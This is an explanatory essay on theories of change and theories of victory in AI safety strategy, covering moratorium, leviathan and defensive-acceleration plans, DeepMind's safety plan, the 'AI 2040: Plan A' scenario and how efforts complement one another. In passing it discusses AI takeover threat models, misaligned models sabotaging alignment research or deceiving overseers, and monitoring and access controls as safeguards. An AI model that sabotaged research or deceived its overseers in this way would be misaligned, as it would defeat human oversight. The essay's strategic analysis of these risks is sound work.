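# Theories of change in AI safety strategy: how they are tested, how they connect, and how to divide effort between exploring and exploiting

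## What a theory of change is, and the questions one level above it

A theory of change explains how a piece of work should lead to a wanted outcome. It sets out the steps in between and what has to be true for each step to bring about the next. The term comes from the evaluation of anti-poverty programmes in the United States. People who work on AI safety, the effort to keep advanced AI systems from causing catastrophes, now use it to explain why their research or lobbying should make a catastrophe less likely. Some of them want a treaty that stops the development of the most powerful systems, while others want to build such systems carefully and use them for safety work. Each camp has a theory of change, written down or not, and whoever allocates money and people has to compare these theories.

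Carol Weiss's chapter *Nothing as Practical as Good Theory* (1995) works through a simple case, a training course for disadvantaged young people. The course teaches work habits and a trade, and its goal is steady employment. Condensed to four arrows, the chain looks like this:

| Arrow | Assumption under it | How it fails in practice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The course opens → young people enrol | News of it reaches them and they want to come | Recruiting proves difficult |
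| They enrol → they learn good habits and a trade | They attend regularly and the trainers teach well | Many drop out or attend erratically |
| They learn → they get jobs | Jobs with adequate pay exist in that trade, and employers hire the trainees | The skills do not match the job market, or employers do not hire |
| They get jobs → they become regular workers with good earnings | They perform well and employers support them | Many leave within a short time |

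Weiss wrote that courses like this raised employment among participants by perhaps 5 to 10 percent at best. In a San Diego scheme that policymakers celebrated, the gain was about 6 percent after two years, and some of it had faded by the fifth. An evaluator who measures only employment can't tell which arrow failed, so Weiss wanted evaluators to track every arrow. The whole chain also depends on the diagnosis that these young people lack work because they lack skills and habits. If the real cause is a shortage of entry-level jobs, excellent teaching will not help much.

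Weiss admitted that few large evaluations of this kind existed and that it was too early to make big promises. The approach still has an added appeal for AI safety. Nobody can repeat the arrival of very powerful AI to see how often it goes well, so most of the evidence will be about the intermediate steps.

### Working backward from the goal

*Theory of Change as a Tool for Strategic Planning* (Anderson, 2004) credits Weiss with popularising the term "theory of change". Weiss sat on the evaluation committee of the Aspen Institute's Roundtable on Community Change, a group that studied neighbourhood programmes, and had argued that complex programmes are hard to evaluate largely because their designers never spell out the small steps between the activity and the long-term goal. Weiss had evaluators start with a given programme and lay out the outcomes they expected from it. The Roundtable adapted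 this idea by having planners work backwards from the goal. They ask what must already be in place for the goal to come about, then ask the same of each answer until they reach something they can start on.

In Anderson's guide *The Community Builder's Approach to Theory of Change*, participants first define the goal precisely ("improved family functioning" is too vague). They then list its four to six most important preconditions, each necessary and all together sufficient, and repeat this for each precondition until they have three to five levels. They may write down only states of the world, not actions, and they imagine that they have unlimited power, so that their own skills don't shape their picture of what the goal needs. They wait until this is done to choose a measurable sign for each precondition, match interventions to the preconditions they can influence, and write out their assumptions.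 The numbers are limited because the boxes multiply quickly. Four preconditions apiece over three levels make 84 boxes, and six apiece over five levels make 9,330, unless branches share some.

Anderson warns facilitators against confusing a sign of success with a cause of it. Immunisation is a precondition for healthy five-year-olds, so a count of immunisations does not show that the children are healthy. The same mistake is easy to make in AI safety, where a count of companies with published safety policies measures an intermediate step but does not show how safe their systems are.

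In an early trial in 2001, the Wallace Foundation gave twelve organisations $75,000 each to plan programmes for children's learning outside school, and had them use the method. The method works backward from a goal, but the foundation had left its own goal vague and had not put it through the same exercise. Anderson reports that neither the foundation nor the Roundtable foresaw how hard this would make it for the grantees to write theories that fitted the foundation's aims.

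### Theories of victory and existential security

A theory of change can cover a single project, while a theory of victory covers the whole problem by describing a secure end state and a route to it. The term "theory of victory" has a separate, military origin. The strategist Colin Gray complained in 1979 that the United States had no theory of victory for nuclear war, and asked how a government could choose its weapons and plans without a picture of an acceptable ending. *On Theories of Victory, Red and Blue* (Roberts, 2020) starts with a dictionary-style definition of the term as a plausible set of principles for overcoming an enemy. It then distinguishes a theory of victory from strategy, which war colleges teach as the matching of ends, ways and means. A planner can match all three without saying why the actions should produce the intended outcome, so nobody can test that reasoning. For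 Roberts, the theory of victory is this missing causal logic.

Some critics of the word "victory" told Roberts that nuclear war has no winners, others that a focus on winning makes for a bad peace, and several preferred "theory of success". Roberts kept "victory" because he thought Russia and China had framed their conflicts with the United States as zero-sum. That reason mostly does not apply to AI safety, where many of the people involved want to avoid the same disaster. "Success" would arguably be a better word there, but people in the field still use "victory".

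Convergence Analysis, a research group on AI strategy, applied the term to AI governance in a 2024 essay. The essay's end state is existential security, in which the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI (human extinction, or the permanent ruin of humanity's prospects) is negligible, either indefinitely or for long enough that people can plan their future carefully. Nuclear deterrence does not meet this standard, because it works only while the nuclear powers act more or less rationally. The essay adds that the end state should keep options open, since a future could be safe but dismal and impossible to change.

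It is worth insisting on negligible risk, though low risk is much easier to achieve, because even a low annual risk accumulates. With a constant chance *p* of catastrophe each year, the chance of getting through *n* years is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero as *n* grows. *Scenario planning for AI x-risk* gives the example of a 1% annual risk, which comes to about 63% over a century, and concludes that a good theory of victory should keep reducing the risk. If the risk starts at 1% a year and halves every decade, the total for all future time is only about 18%. A commenter on that essay objected that a constant risk is fine if it is tiny enough, say one failure in many millions of years, and under the formula this is true for any future of limited length.

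Convergence Analysis requires much less than that, only an expected time to failure of several hundred or several thousand years. At a constant one-in-a-thousand risk per year, the chance of catastrophe is still nearly 10% per century. Few people would call this negligible, so the definition seems to depend on its second half, which is about having long enough to plan.

### The main theories in AI safety

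Convergence Analysis describes three theories of victory and does not choose between them.

In a moratorium, countries agree to stop AI development beyond some threshold for as long as necessary, and enforce the agreement by controlling the computing power that large AI systems need. If it holds, it works, and humanity can lift it later. But it is hard to sustain because each country has reason to fear that a rival will carry on and gain a decisive advantage. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models this contest formally and finds that a moratorium can serve a state's own interest once the expected harm from an uncontrolled superintelligence exceeds the expected benefit of supremacy, though the room for one currently looks limited. The scenario *AI 2040: Plan A*, by Thomas Larsen, Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors, presents a related but time-limited approach. *AI 2027's author returns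 with a plan to change the ending* (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026) summarises the scenario: the United States and China strike a verified deal that delays superintelligence until 2040 and spend the time on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. *AI 2040* (Tremlett, 2026) describes the scenario as a positive vision rather than a straightforward prediction.

The second theory is an "AI leviathan", a single well-controlled AI system, or an agency equipped with one, that prevents anyone else from building dangerous AI. The precedent is Bertrand Russell's suggestion just after Hiroshima that the United States use its temporary monopoly on the bomb to impose disarmament. A leviathan would solve the enforcement problem, but a mistake in building it could be permanent. Convergence Analysis considers it not worth trying if the first such system is more likely to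 pursue harmful goals than a moratorium is to succeed without it. That comparison looks wrong. The risk of harmful goals should be compared with the chance that the moratorium fails. Suppose the chance of harmful goals is 30% and the chance of a successful moratorium is 20%. Under Convergence Analysis's rule, the leviathan is not worth trying, even though it would turn out well 70% of the time and the moratorium would fail 80% of the time. Even the corrected rule leaves out the risk that people could misuse a perfectly controlled system.

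Defensive acceleration means speeding up technologies that favour defence, such as cybersecurity and protection against pandemics, until defensive uses of AI have a lasting lead over offensive ones. Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, introduced the term. The plan doesn't put any technology off-limits forever. But private companies have little reason to prioritise defence, and it is often hard to tell in advance which side a technology will favour. If the plan also requires countries to hold back offensive AI, it has the same problem as the moratorium.

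Most technical work rests on a different theory, which is to make the first very capable systems safe enough to help with whatever comes next. *Have we already lost?* (2026) reconstructs the version its author held in mid-2024. The plan was to gain time, mainly through companies' promises to pause if their systems became dangerous enough, and to develop AI systems that could do useful research, along with the means to align or control them. Those systems would then work on technical and policy solutions for superintelligence. Under this plan, the safety methods only have to work on systems that double or triple the pace of research, not on a superintelligence.

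Tests for dangerous capabilities were part of this plan. Researchers would build the tests, and alarming results would raise political will, meaning how much governments and companies will sacrifice to reduce AI risk. Companies would also use the results to determine when their promises applied, and would then pause, giving researchers more time. The step from results to pause assumes that companies will keep their promises when doing so is expensive.

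It is debatable how widely people held the plan. A commenter on the essay called it the plan of Constellation, an AI safety research centre in Berkeley, and said that others had worked to preserve different plans. Google DeepMind's approach also states what has to hold. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) lists five assumptions: AI developers stay within the current paradigm, capabilities do not stop at the human level, timelines are uncertain, AI that automates research could speed up progress, and capabilities do not jump suddenly while computing power and research effort grow smoothly. The last assumption matters most for getting help from early systems, because if each generation is only somewhat stronger than the one before, methods that worked on the old one have a fair chance of working on the new one.

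The technical theory is not, strictly speaking, a theory of victory, because it names no secure end state. The time and the AI labour could support either a moratorium or the building of a leviathan. *Strategic Visions in AI Governance*, by Delaney, Kostylew and colleagues, divides the field differently, into nine "strategic visions" that vary in how much governments take part and how centralised AI development is. The paper assesses them against the risks of war and concentration of power as well as AI takeover.

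### Questions about the theories themselves

In 2019 Rozendal, Shovelain and Kristoffersson sorted research by how directly it bears on action. Values research is about what is worth wanting, and it produces a high-level goal such as minimising existential risk. Strategy research is about how best to reach that goal, for instance how to divide resources between different existential risks. Tactics research is about how to carry out one part of the resulting plan; their example is how to foster trust between the American and Chinese governments on AI. Implementation comes after tactics research. They acknowledge that the line between strategy and tactics is blurry. All the levels draw on facts about the world and on better research methods.

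People who skip the strategy level still have a strategy, but they haven't examined it. Rozendal and colleagues give the example of trying to persuade influential people of whatever seems important. They think strategy research deserves priority at a certain stage in a field's growth, and that the field of existential risk reduction was at that stage when they wrote.

Choosing among theories of change is strategy research, and it raises four questions that we can't answer from within any single theory. One is how complete each theory is. *Have we already lost?* reports that turning AI labour into solutions was the step that got the least effort, and that many people hoped to improvise it.

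Another question is how the theories affect one another. Weiss imagined a preschool teacher who believes in unconditional affection, but whose supervisor wants children to earn approval by learning their numbers and colours. Both theories are sensible, but the two people's efforts could cancel out. A government that races to build a leviathan while its diplomats negotiate a moratorium would have much the same problem.

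Another question is which theory to back when nobody knows what conditions will hold. *Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies* finds that cooperative development is most effective if there is plenty of time and alignment is fairly easy, but that a global moratorium may be necessary if alignment is very hard. The difficulty of alignment is therefore a crux, meaning an uncertain question whose answer would change which theory someone prefers.

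The remaining question is how to split effort between exploration and exploitation. Exploitation means pursuing the best option known so far, such as returning to a decent restaurant found on the first evening of a week in a strange town. Exploration means spending effort on an option whose value is not yet known, such as trying a different restaurant. The new restaurant may be worse, which loses one evening, but if it is better, it can improve every evening left in the week. Prioritization is a separate activity that compares the options already found. In AI safety, refining the tests for dangerous capabilities is exploitation for anyone who already backs the plan that includes them. Convergence Analysis ends its essay by asking for new theories of victory, which is exploration, and for thorough evaluations of the existing ones, which is prioritization.

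## How complete the existing theories are, and how to test them

A vague theory of change is harder to criticize than a detailed one because it commits its backers to less. Anyone comparing theories therefore needs a standard of completeness, or the vaguest will tend to look best.

### What a developed theory contains

Convergence Analysis says a theory of victory should have an end state that is secure and keeps options open, and a route there that is plausible and prescribes action. Persuading every major AI company to stop at once, voluntarily, is a clear instruction but has almost no chance of working. Hoping that an unforeseen technical barrier halts AI development might work out, but it gives nobody anything to do. The theory should also hold up across scenarios that differ in, for example, how soon transformative AI arrives and how hard it is to make safe. Convergence Analysis expects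 a theory this robust to be a set of conditionals, with the end state and route to pursue depending on how the world turns out.

These criteria leave out named actors and early signs of failure, and a working plan can hardly work without either. The step "Countries verify each other's compliance" is incomplete until someone has decided which agency inspects what. Signs that the theory is failing need to appear early enough for people to change course. If a plan relies on companies' promises to pause, a good sign to watch for is a company rewriting its promise as its systems approach the threshold.

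A developed theory should also state its conditions. Convergence Analysis's conditionals partly do this. Earlier, Weiss and Anderson both had people write out the assumptions behind each step.

### The condition test

Once someone has stated the conditions, a simple calculation becomes possible. Suppose a plan works only if conditions C₁ to Cₙ all hold. Its chance of success is then

P(success) = P(C₁) × P(C₂ | C₁) × … × P(Cₙ | C₁, …, Cₙ₋₁),

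where each factor is the chance that a condition holds given that all the earlier ones do. With eight conditions at 0.9 apiece, the product is 0.9⁸, or about 0.43. So a person could find every single step convincing and still have to expect the plan to fail more often than not. At 0.95 apiece the plan reaches 0.66. To get it to 0.9, each factor has to be almost 0.99.

Michael Dickens, in *We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans* (2026), applied the same reasoning, without the numbers, to the safety plan that Google DeepMind published in April 2025. Dickens considered it the best plan from any leading AI company, but wrote most of the essay that spring and was unsure a year later whether the ranking still held. The table compares the eight conditions Dickens found with *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, the paper that contains the plan.

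| Dickens's condition | The position of Google DeepMind's researchers |
| --- | --- |
| Capabilities improve at a fairly predictable pace, without unexpectedly large jumps | They assume no large jumps relative to inputs such as computing power and research effort |
| After stronger capabilities emerge, there is time to work out safeguards | Automated research could leave very little time, so AI may have to take on more of the safety work |
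| Someone can tell which level of capability is dangerous | They set thresholds on capability tests and forecast when models will cross them |
| The tests bring out dangerous capabilities where these exist | They try to misuse their own models, and concede that a real attacker may try much harder |
| The AI that helps with alignment is itself aligned, or misalignment is easy to spot, or alignment is unnecessary | Only an aligned AI will "try its best" to align its successor |
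| Google spends enough computing power on alignment instead of something more profitable | They expect AI to speed up safety and capabilities research about equally at first, and allow that safety may later need more investment |
| An AI good enough to solve alignment is not yet an existential threat | Monitoring and access controls should prevent severe harm even from a misaligned model |
| An AI short of superintelligence can solve alignment | Each generation of AI would align the next |

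Dickens's list mostly holds up in the comparison, but its last four conditions are too strict for nearer systems. They concern bootstrapping, the use of aligned AI systems to align their successors. The DeepMind researchers don't need bootstrapping for the systems they mainly plan for, which match or exceed the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. They see automated safety research as a way to go faster, not as the main aim, and they defer the specific risks of superintelligence to later work. If superintelligence comes, they expect bootstrapping to be a key part of keeping it safe. A reader who cares only about the nearer systems therefore needs only the first four conditions, whose probabilities multiply to 0.66 if each is 0.9.

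Dickens is too generous about the fifth condition, praising its "or" because the plan seems to have several ways to meet it. The researchers think that only their first line of defence, training an aligned model, makes bootstrapping possible. The second line, monitoring and security, is meant only to prevent severe harm. A misaligned model could sabotage alignment research without causing severe harm, and novel research is hard to check. The plan therefore has two chances to avoid a catastrophe with nearer-term systems, but depends on the first line to reach superintelligence.

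The condition about jumps is also looser than "a predictable pace" suggests. Progress could become extremely fast in calendar time without violating it, as long as computing power and research effort grew to match. *On Google's Safety Plan* describes the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, two of OpenAI's language models, as a fairly discontinuous jump. It also quotes a reply, apparently from researchers on the paper it discusses, saying that such jumps are clearly consistent with the assumption and that a release can look like a leap to users when the developer saw steady progress.

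Dickens notes that the plan depends on many more than eight conditions. One is that developers keep building AI within the current paradigm. The DeepMind researchers describe two developments that would prove this assumption wrong. If progress within the paradigm stalled, much of their research would lose its relevance, but the danger would also shrink, so the plan would fail gracefully. If a new paradigm took over, they would have to rethink the approach fundamentally. Another condition is that rival companies adopt similar safeguards, because otherwise an attacker can switch to a less secure system. The researchers leave that to governance, which they consider at least as important as the technical work. They call the paper a roadmap and a research agenda. As a theory of victory, it has an actor, stated conditions and some signs of failure, but no end state.

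### Breadth-first plans

Dickens calls a plan of this kind depth-first, because it goes from one step to the next and a single false condition can make it fail. Dickens's breadth-first plan combines actions that rest on different conditions. If one action needs condition A, another needs B and a third needs C, the plan fails only if all three conditions are false. If each condition independently has an even chance of being true, a depth-first plan that needs all three succeeds one time in eight, while the breadth-first plan succeeds seven times in eight.

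That example relies heavily on the assumption of independence, but one cause can defeat several approaches together. The three actions also have to share a budget, and Dickens doesn't discuss what each loses by sharing.

Dickens wants breadth inside each component too, but thinks it matters most at the root, where the largest share of the probability is. Writing a plan this way shows which routes depend on the fewest conditions and where the biggest gaps are. Dickens considers a report by Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher, which covers four scenarios, the broadest published plan. Dickens would like AI companies to publish what they will do if a step in their main plan fails, and governments to require plans for a list of possible futures, such as different speeds of AI progress.

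In the comments, one reader asked what a breadth-first plan could even be. The reader argued that either a single training run makes an AI wildly superhuman without warning, in which case we are doomed, or progress is predictable, in which case humanity needs a chain of AIs that each reliably align the next. This overlooks every plan in which nobody builds the chain, such as a moratorium. Another reader's small example of breadth was to pay people to write stories and essays about well-behaved AI systems, and get developers to give those texts extra weight in training. This probably wouldn't do much, but it would cost little and wouldn't interfere with anyone else's work.

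### Where multiplication misleads

Splitting a plan into many steps can make it look worse than it is. The formula requires the chance of each condition given the earlier ones, but it is easy to judge each condition on its own and multiply those chances instead. If eight conditions each have a 0.9 chance on their own and nothing else is known, the plan's chance could be anywhere from 0.2 (if no two conditions ever fail together) to 0.9 (if they always fail together).

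A shared cause makes the plan more likely to succeed. Suppose alignment is easy with probability 0.8. If it is easy, each condition holds with probability 0.99, and if not, each holds with probability 0.54. The conditions are independent within each case. Each condition still has a 0.9 chance overall, but the plan succeeds about 74% of the time, because if the first few conditions hold, alignment is very probably easy. Given the other seven, the eighth condition has a chance of nearly 0.99.

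Backups also help. If every step has an alternative that works half the time when the main method fails, each step's chance of success rises from 0.9 to 0.95 and the plan's from 0.43 to 0.66. The formula also treats a plan as all or nothing, but many plans can partly succeed. Ryan Greenblatt, who co-wrote *AI 2040: Plan A*, thinks that plan would still do a good deal of good if governments carried it out partially or badly (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, 2026).

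People can also err in the other direction, by leaving conditions off the list. Listing eight conditions when there should be sixteen makes the plan look more likely to succeed than it is. Dickens concedes in a footnote that the joint probability matters, not the number of conditions, so a critic can't refute a plan by counting its conditions. The test is probably most useful for finding the condition least likely to hold.

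A low product is also no reason to drop a plan if the alternatives do worse. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, first thought that Plan A was unrealistic because too many unlikely things had to go right. Hobbhahn only later took this to mean that the problem was really hard and that Plan A was the best plan available.

### Writing the plan out as a scenario

A list of conditions doesn't show whether the steps fit together in time. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the forecast *AI 2027*, therefore recommends writing the plan as a story, period by period, and asking at each point what happens next. Its *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* describes the method and gives examples of proposals that fail this test. Someone who calls for "democratic, multinational" AI development may find, when they try to write the story, that they had nothing more specific in mind.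 Someone who wants America to beat China to human-level AI has to decide what America then does with its one-year lead. A law that makes developers liable for damage would not change much if an American company suspected that its best AI was misaligned while a Chinese rival was two months behind.

The writer should also keep checking whether the world is in equilibrium, meaning that every actor has already done what best serves its interests. For example, countries that sign a treaty under pressure will look for ways out of it, and a story in which they don't is too optimistic. One reader objected that some leaders act on ego or whim, so a story in which all governments are rational may also be misleading.

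The AI Futures Project found a gap in its own draft this way. It wanted the United States and China to agree on a pause before either had an AI that could outperform the best human programmers. It then noticed that much of the technology for verifying such an agreement didn't exist, so it added a crash programme earlier in the story to develop that technology, and changed its policy priorities accordingly. A list of conditions might well have included "verification works", but writing the story showed when verification would have to be ready.

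The group acknowledges that the method has weaknesses. A story follows one path and doesn't show which parts its writers are sure of. People also rate events as more likely when they can easily picture them, so the writers may come to believe their own story. The group regards a plausible scenario as a minimum requirement for a plan, but not as enough reason to adopt it.

### What Plan A specifies

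*AI 2040: Plan A*, which the group released in July 2026, is the fullest use of the method so far. Larsen told Axios for its *First look* (2026) that the plan would spread the development of superintelligence over many years, "maybe a decade or so," instead of one. In the story, AI dominates the 2028 American presidential election, and the deal with China follows in 2029. As Mowshowitz summarises it, the two countries take joint control of the supply of AI chips, locate the existing large concentrations of chips, audit every data centre and share their research. Each side can also destroy the other's computing power but would lose its own by doing so, an arrangement the group calls mutually assured compute destruction. The plan includes a dividend to citizens from the resulting economic growth, and the group also sketches what to do if there is no deal.

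The actors and machinery are thus unusually clear, but the end state is less so. Under Plan A, humanity hands over to AI systems in 2040, and the security of that handover depends on whether the previous decade's alignment research has worked. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours halting development, thinks people working on alignment with AI help would probably converge on wrong answers. But Soares also sees some chance that the plan would produce evidence alarming enough to make leaders shut development down, which would give the plan a second way to succeed.

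*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* (2026) makes the most specific criticism, arguing that half of the deal is missing. The scenario covers in detail how each country would see the other's computing and could destroy it, but has almost nothing on how they would settle a disagreement short of that. In a 2031 episode, a Chinese company makes progress on AI that keeps learning while in use. American regulators want to ban the technique and Chinese regulators don't, so the two presidents threaten and yell at each other until they reach a bargain. The critique points out that agreements exist largely to replace such contests with procedures, and cites the World Trade Organization's dispute system. The procedure may be missing because any rule that suited the United States would tend not to suit China.

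One author replied that the team had debated how much structure to impose and still thought it had chosen well. The author invited better proposals and argued that even the loose version would improve on the status quo. The critic answered that the looseness would keep governments from signing, because they would be putting their economies at the mercy of a rival. The critic added that radar can detect a missile launch, but a dangerous AI project gives no clear signal for the other side to act on. The critic has the stronger argument, because a plan that would improve on the status quo once in force can still lack something it needs to be adopted.

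Others objected that the scenario leaves out the politics. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that a scenario meant to stress-test a policy cannot "simply stipulate the political transformation" the policy requires. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's page asked why the American government doesn't just take over the AI companies in a world where they frighten voters this much. Asking the equilibrium question should have raised that possibility.

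Richard Ngo, who helped critique drafts of the plan, complained that an optimistic forecast makes it hard to tell which parts the authors want and which they include for realism. In reply, Larsen pointed to a supplement that separates the two.

In the discussion under the AI Futures Project's announcement, a reader worried that if researchers publish a sufficiently efficient algorithm, people could run a superhuman AI on modest hardware, and control of large data centres would no longer help. Another reader pointed out that the plan includes measures to slow algorithmic progress. The first reader wanted legal limits on the spread of research findings. One of the authors replied that such limits would make it harder for the public to judge the risks, but was open to them if there were the political will.

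The authors individually put the chance that Plan A happens at 3% to 15%, and the chance that the agreement collapses or becomes seriously impaired within ten years at about 48%, according to Friedman. Kokotajlo has since revised the estimate of how likely policymakers are to adopt the plan, according to the legal publication Lawfare. If the 3% to 15% range covers only signing the agreement, the chance that governments sign it and that it lasts ten years is between about 2% and 8%. A passage from the scenario, quoted by a reader under *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, puts the chance that a secret project develops highly capable AI undetected before 2040 at only about 10%. So the authors worry more about the politics than about cheating, and their critics found the plan least detailed on the politics.

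Drafting a treaty is another way to make a plan specific. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains the full text of an example agreement, with commentary and the assumptions that set it apart from other plans. It also lists the agreement's drawbacks, including that the United States would give up its lead in AI and that inspections may leak sensitive information.

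### How complete the published plans are

In *What's the short timeline plan?* (January 2025), Hobbhahn complained that detailed public plans were lacking. Hobbhahn thought it plausible that an AI could replace a top researcher at a leading AI company by 2027. Even people who expected this to take longer should give it at least a 10% chance, Hobbhahn argued, which was enough to make it irresponsible to act without a clear plan. Hobbhahn considered the companies' safety policies a good start but not detailed enough, and wanted the companies to publish full plans, without the secrets, so that outsiders could criticise and improve them. Hobbhahn also proposed a plan and listed its defects. For example, it didn't state how much risk was acceptable, and it assumed a company that would refuse to pause for more than three months but might accept other expensive measures.

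Google DeepMind's paper appeared three months later and partly answers the complaint. The companies' formal policies answer less of it. AISafety.info's *All the labs AI safety plans* (2025) compares the policies of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI and finds that they share a basic structure, in which the company promises to test its systems for dangerous capabilities during development and to add safeguards if it finds any. This promise is a single if-then statement, and a theory of victory needs many more of them.

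*Big Picture AI Safety* (FAR AI, 2024) found little agreement among 17 experts interviewed between March 2023 and February 2024. The interviewer asked, among other things, which activity would reduce existential risk most, what its theory of change was and whether it could backfire. Seven of the 17 expected the first human-level AI to resemble the language models of the time, and four expected something quite different. Seven broadly accepted the story of a takeover by misaligned AI, and two explicitly rejected it. There was no consensus on the field's mistakes. Some blamed it for supporting the leading AI companies, and others for advocating a pause. These counts are only a rough guide to opinion at the time, because the sample was small and included nobody from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and not every interview covered every topic.

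Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* covers the research agendas themselves, based on about two hours of work per entry, and gives many of them a theory of change. The theory for iterative alignment, the common practice of adjusting a model's behaviour through further training, is mostly a string of about ten assumptions. These include that progress is generally smooth, that it is hard for a model to deceive people on the first try, and that training for wanted behaviour also removes unwanted behaviour. The reviewers estimate that more than 500 people work on iterative alignment in some sense. The reviewers assembled the string of assumptions themselves, and many of those people might describe their reasons differently, but the theory as written would be a poor candidate for the condition test.

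The review also lists each company's public alignment agenda. Google DeepMind has the April 2025 paper, Anthropic has several separate documents, and OpenAI's entry is "None". The reviewers averaged safety scores from three outside graders, which gave 51% for Anthropic, 33% for OpenAI, 27% for Google DeepMind, and 17% each for Meta and xAI. OpenAI scored above Google DeepMind despite having no public agenda, while Google DeepMind's was very long. The graders evidently rewarded other things, so their scores are weak evidence of how complete a company's plan is.

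Evaluation research offers only thin support for the idea that an explicit theory makes the work itself go better. Weiss could cite few large evaluations, and the Wallace Foundation's grantees struggled with the method. The AI Futures Project's verification gap is a clearer example of success, though so far only a plan has improved, not an outcome. To learn more, evaluators would have to compare similar programmes with and without a written theory. Writing a theory also takes time, and a handful of the experts FAR AI interviewed thought people in AI safety already spend too much time on theories of impact.

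### A plan or a playbook

Holden Karnofsky thinks AI safety may not need a plan. Plans suit projects like founding a company, where doing nothing guarantees failure and success requires reaching several goals that nobody reaches by default. He doesn't think AI risk is like that, and sees a real chance of avoiding an AI takeover even if the AI safety field stops growing. He prefers a playbook, a set of actions that each help a little if they go fairly well and a lot if they go very well, even if people neglect the others. The main ones are alignment research, standards and monitoring, careful AI companies, and information security. People can try several, do more of what works, and choose between them largely based on their own strengths.

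Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 50%, and each of four actions removes a tenth of the remaining risk. Together they reduce it to about 33%, and each is worth doing even if nobody does the others. Now suppose instead that catastrophe is nearly certain unless all four succeed. Three successes are then worth almost nothing, so someone needs a plan for achieving all four. Which case is closer to reality depends mainly on how likely things are to go well without unusual effort, and Karnofsky acknowledges that people who think this is very unlikely will want something more like a plan.

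A playbook still needs theories of change, because each action in it has to work somehow. Karnofsky calls helping a careful AI company the trickiest item on the list, with the greatest potential for harm. The company's leaders can always argue for moving fast now to do good later, and outsiders can't easily tell whether they mean it. If they don't, even a small success in helping the company does some harm.

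The two forms also overlap in practice. Redwood Research's *Planning for Extreme AI Risks* describes what an imaginary developer called Magma should do if it cared only about preventing takeovers. Its author calls it a "rough-and-ready playbook" and warns against following it to the letter. Yet it includes goals, strategies for reaching them and rules of thumb for moving resources from one goal to another over time, which is more than some documents presented as plans include.

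## How theories of change help, replace or undermine one another

The value of some actions depends on what happens to others, although Karnofsky's playbook assumes that each action keeps most of its value regardless. A year of extra time is worth more if researchers have a good use for it, while a second method of verifying a treaty is worth little once the first one works. Anyone who divides money or people between theories of change needs some idea of which actions make each other more valuable and which can replace each other.

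### Measuring the interaction

Let R be the chance of a good outcome. The interaction of two efforts is

I = R(both) − R(first only) − R(second only) + R(neither).

The interaction is what the second effort adds when somebody makes the first, R(both) − R(first only), minus what it adds when nobody does, R(second only) − R(neither). The efforts are complements if the interaction is positive and substitutes if it is negative.

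Suppose a good outcome needs two steps, and neither step happens unless someone works on it. Work on the first step succeeds with chance *p*, and if it does, work on the second succeeds with chance *q*. R(both) is *pq* and the other three values are zero, so the interaction is +*pq*.

Now suppose either of two independent routes is enough for a good outcome. R(first only) is *p*, R(second only) is *q* and R(neither) is zero. With both efforts, the outcome is bad only if both routes fail, so R(both) = 1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*) = *p* + *q* − *pq*. Subtracting *p* and *q* leaves an interaction of −*pq*. With *p* = 0.5 and *q* = 0.4, the interaction is +0.20 for the two steps and −0.20 for the two routes.

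In practice, things usually have some chance of going well without either effort. In the following table, R is 0.40 with neither effort and 0.50 with either one alone.

| R(both) | What the second effort adds to the first | Interaction | Relation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.70 | 0.20 | +0.10 | Complements |
| 0.55 | 0.05 | −0.05 | Substitutes |
| 0.45 | −0.05 | −0.15 | Conflict |

Two efforts conflict when R(both) is below R for one of them alone. In the last row, the second effort isn't worth making even if it takes no resources. Substitutes are a much milder problem because the second effort still helps, as in the middle row, and is worth making if it takes few enough resources.

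An effort that does harm by itself can still be a complement to another. In a hypothetical case, founding another leading AI company lowers R from 0.40 to 0.30, while binding safety rules raise it to 0.50. The two together raise it to 0.55, because the company shows that the rules are workable. The interaction is +0.15, so whether founding the company is a good idea depends on whether the rules will be adopted.

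No reliable estimates of the four values exist for any real pair of AI safety efforts. People mostly argue about whether the interaction is positive or negative and what causes it.

### Slowing development and technical research

Slowing AI development gives safety researchers more time, and the value of that time depends largely on their work. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei argued that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk if "we used that time to advance alignment", according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, had similarly told Fortune (2026) that earlier, temporary slowdowns were a good first step, but he wanted companies to use the time for serious preventative controls, which still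 seemed to be missing.

Amodei also described current models as a nearly endless source of insight into how to build AI well and what can go wrong with it. If so, when a slowdown happens matters as well as how long it lasts, because a year's pause before such models existed would have left researchers with less to study.

How much alignment research and a slowdown complement each other depends on how hard alignment is. If it is easy, researchers will finish in time anyway and a slowdown adds little. If it is extremely hard, an extra year or two won't be enough. They complement each other most in between, when the research would take slightly longer than the time available. Amodei seems to think we are in that range. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, disagrees on behalf of the AI Futures Project, and expects that making the risk very small will take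 many years of slowdown, even with AI systems speeding up the safety research.

Opponents of slowing also point out that chips and algorithms may keep improving during a pause, so that capabilities jump when it ends. Some of the time gained would then be lost at a worse moment.

### How much time one company can buy

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building a large model, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage. Amodei says the delay was mainly meant to improve alignment and the security of the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model, which a thief could copy), and that no incident prompted it. He calls six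 weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

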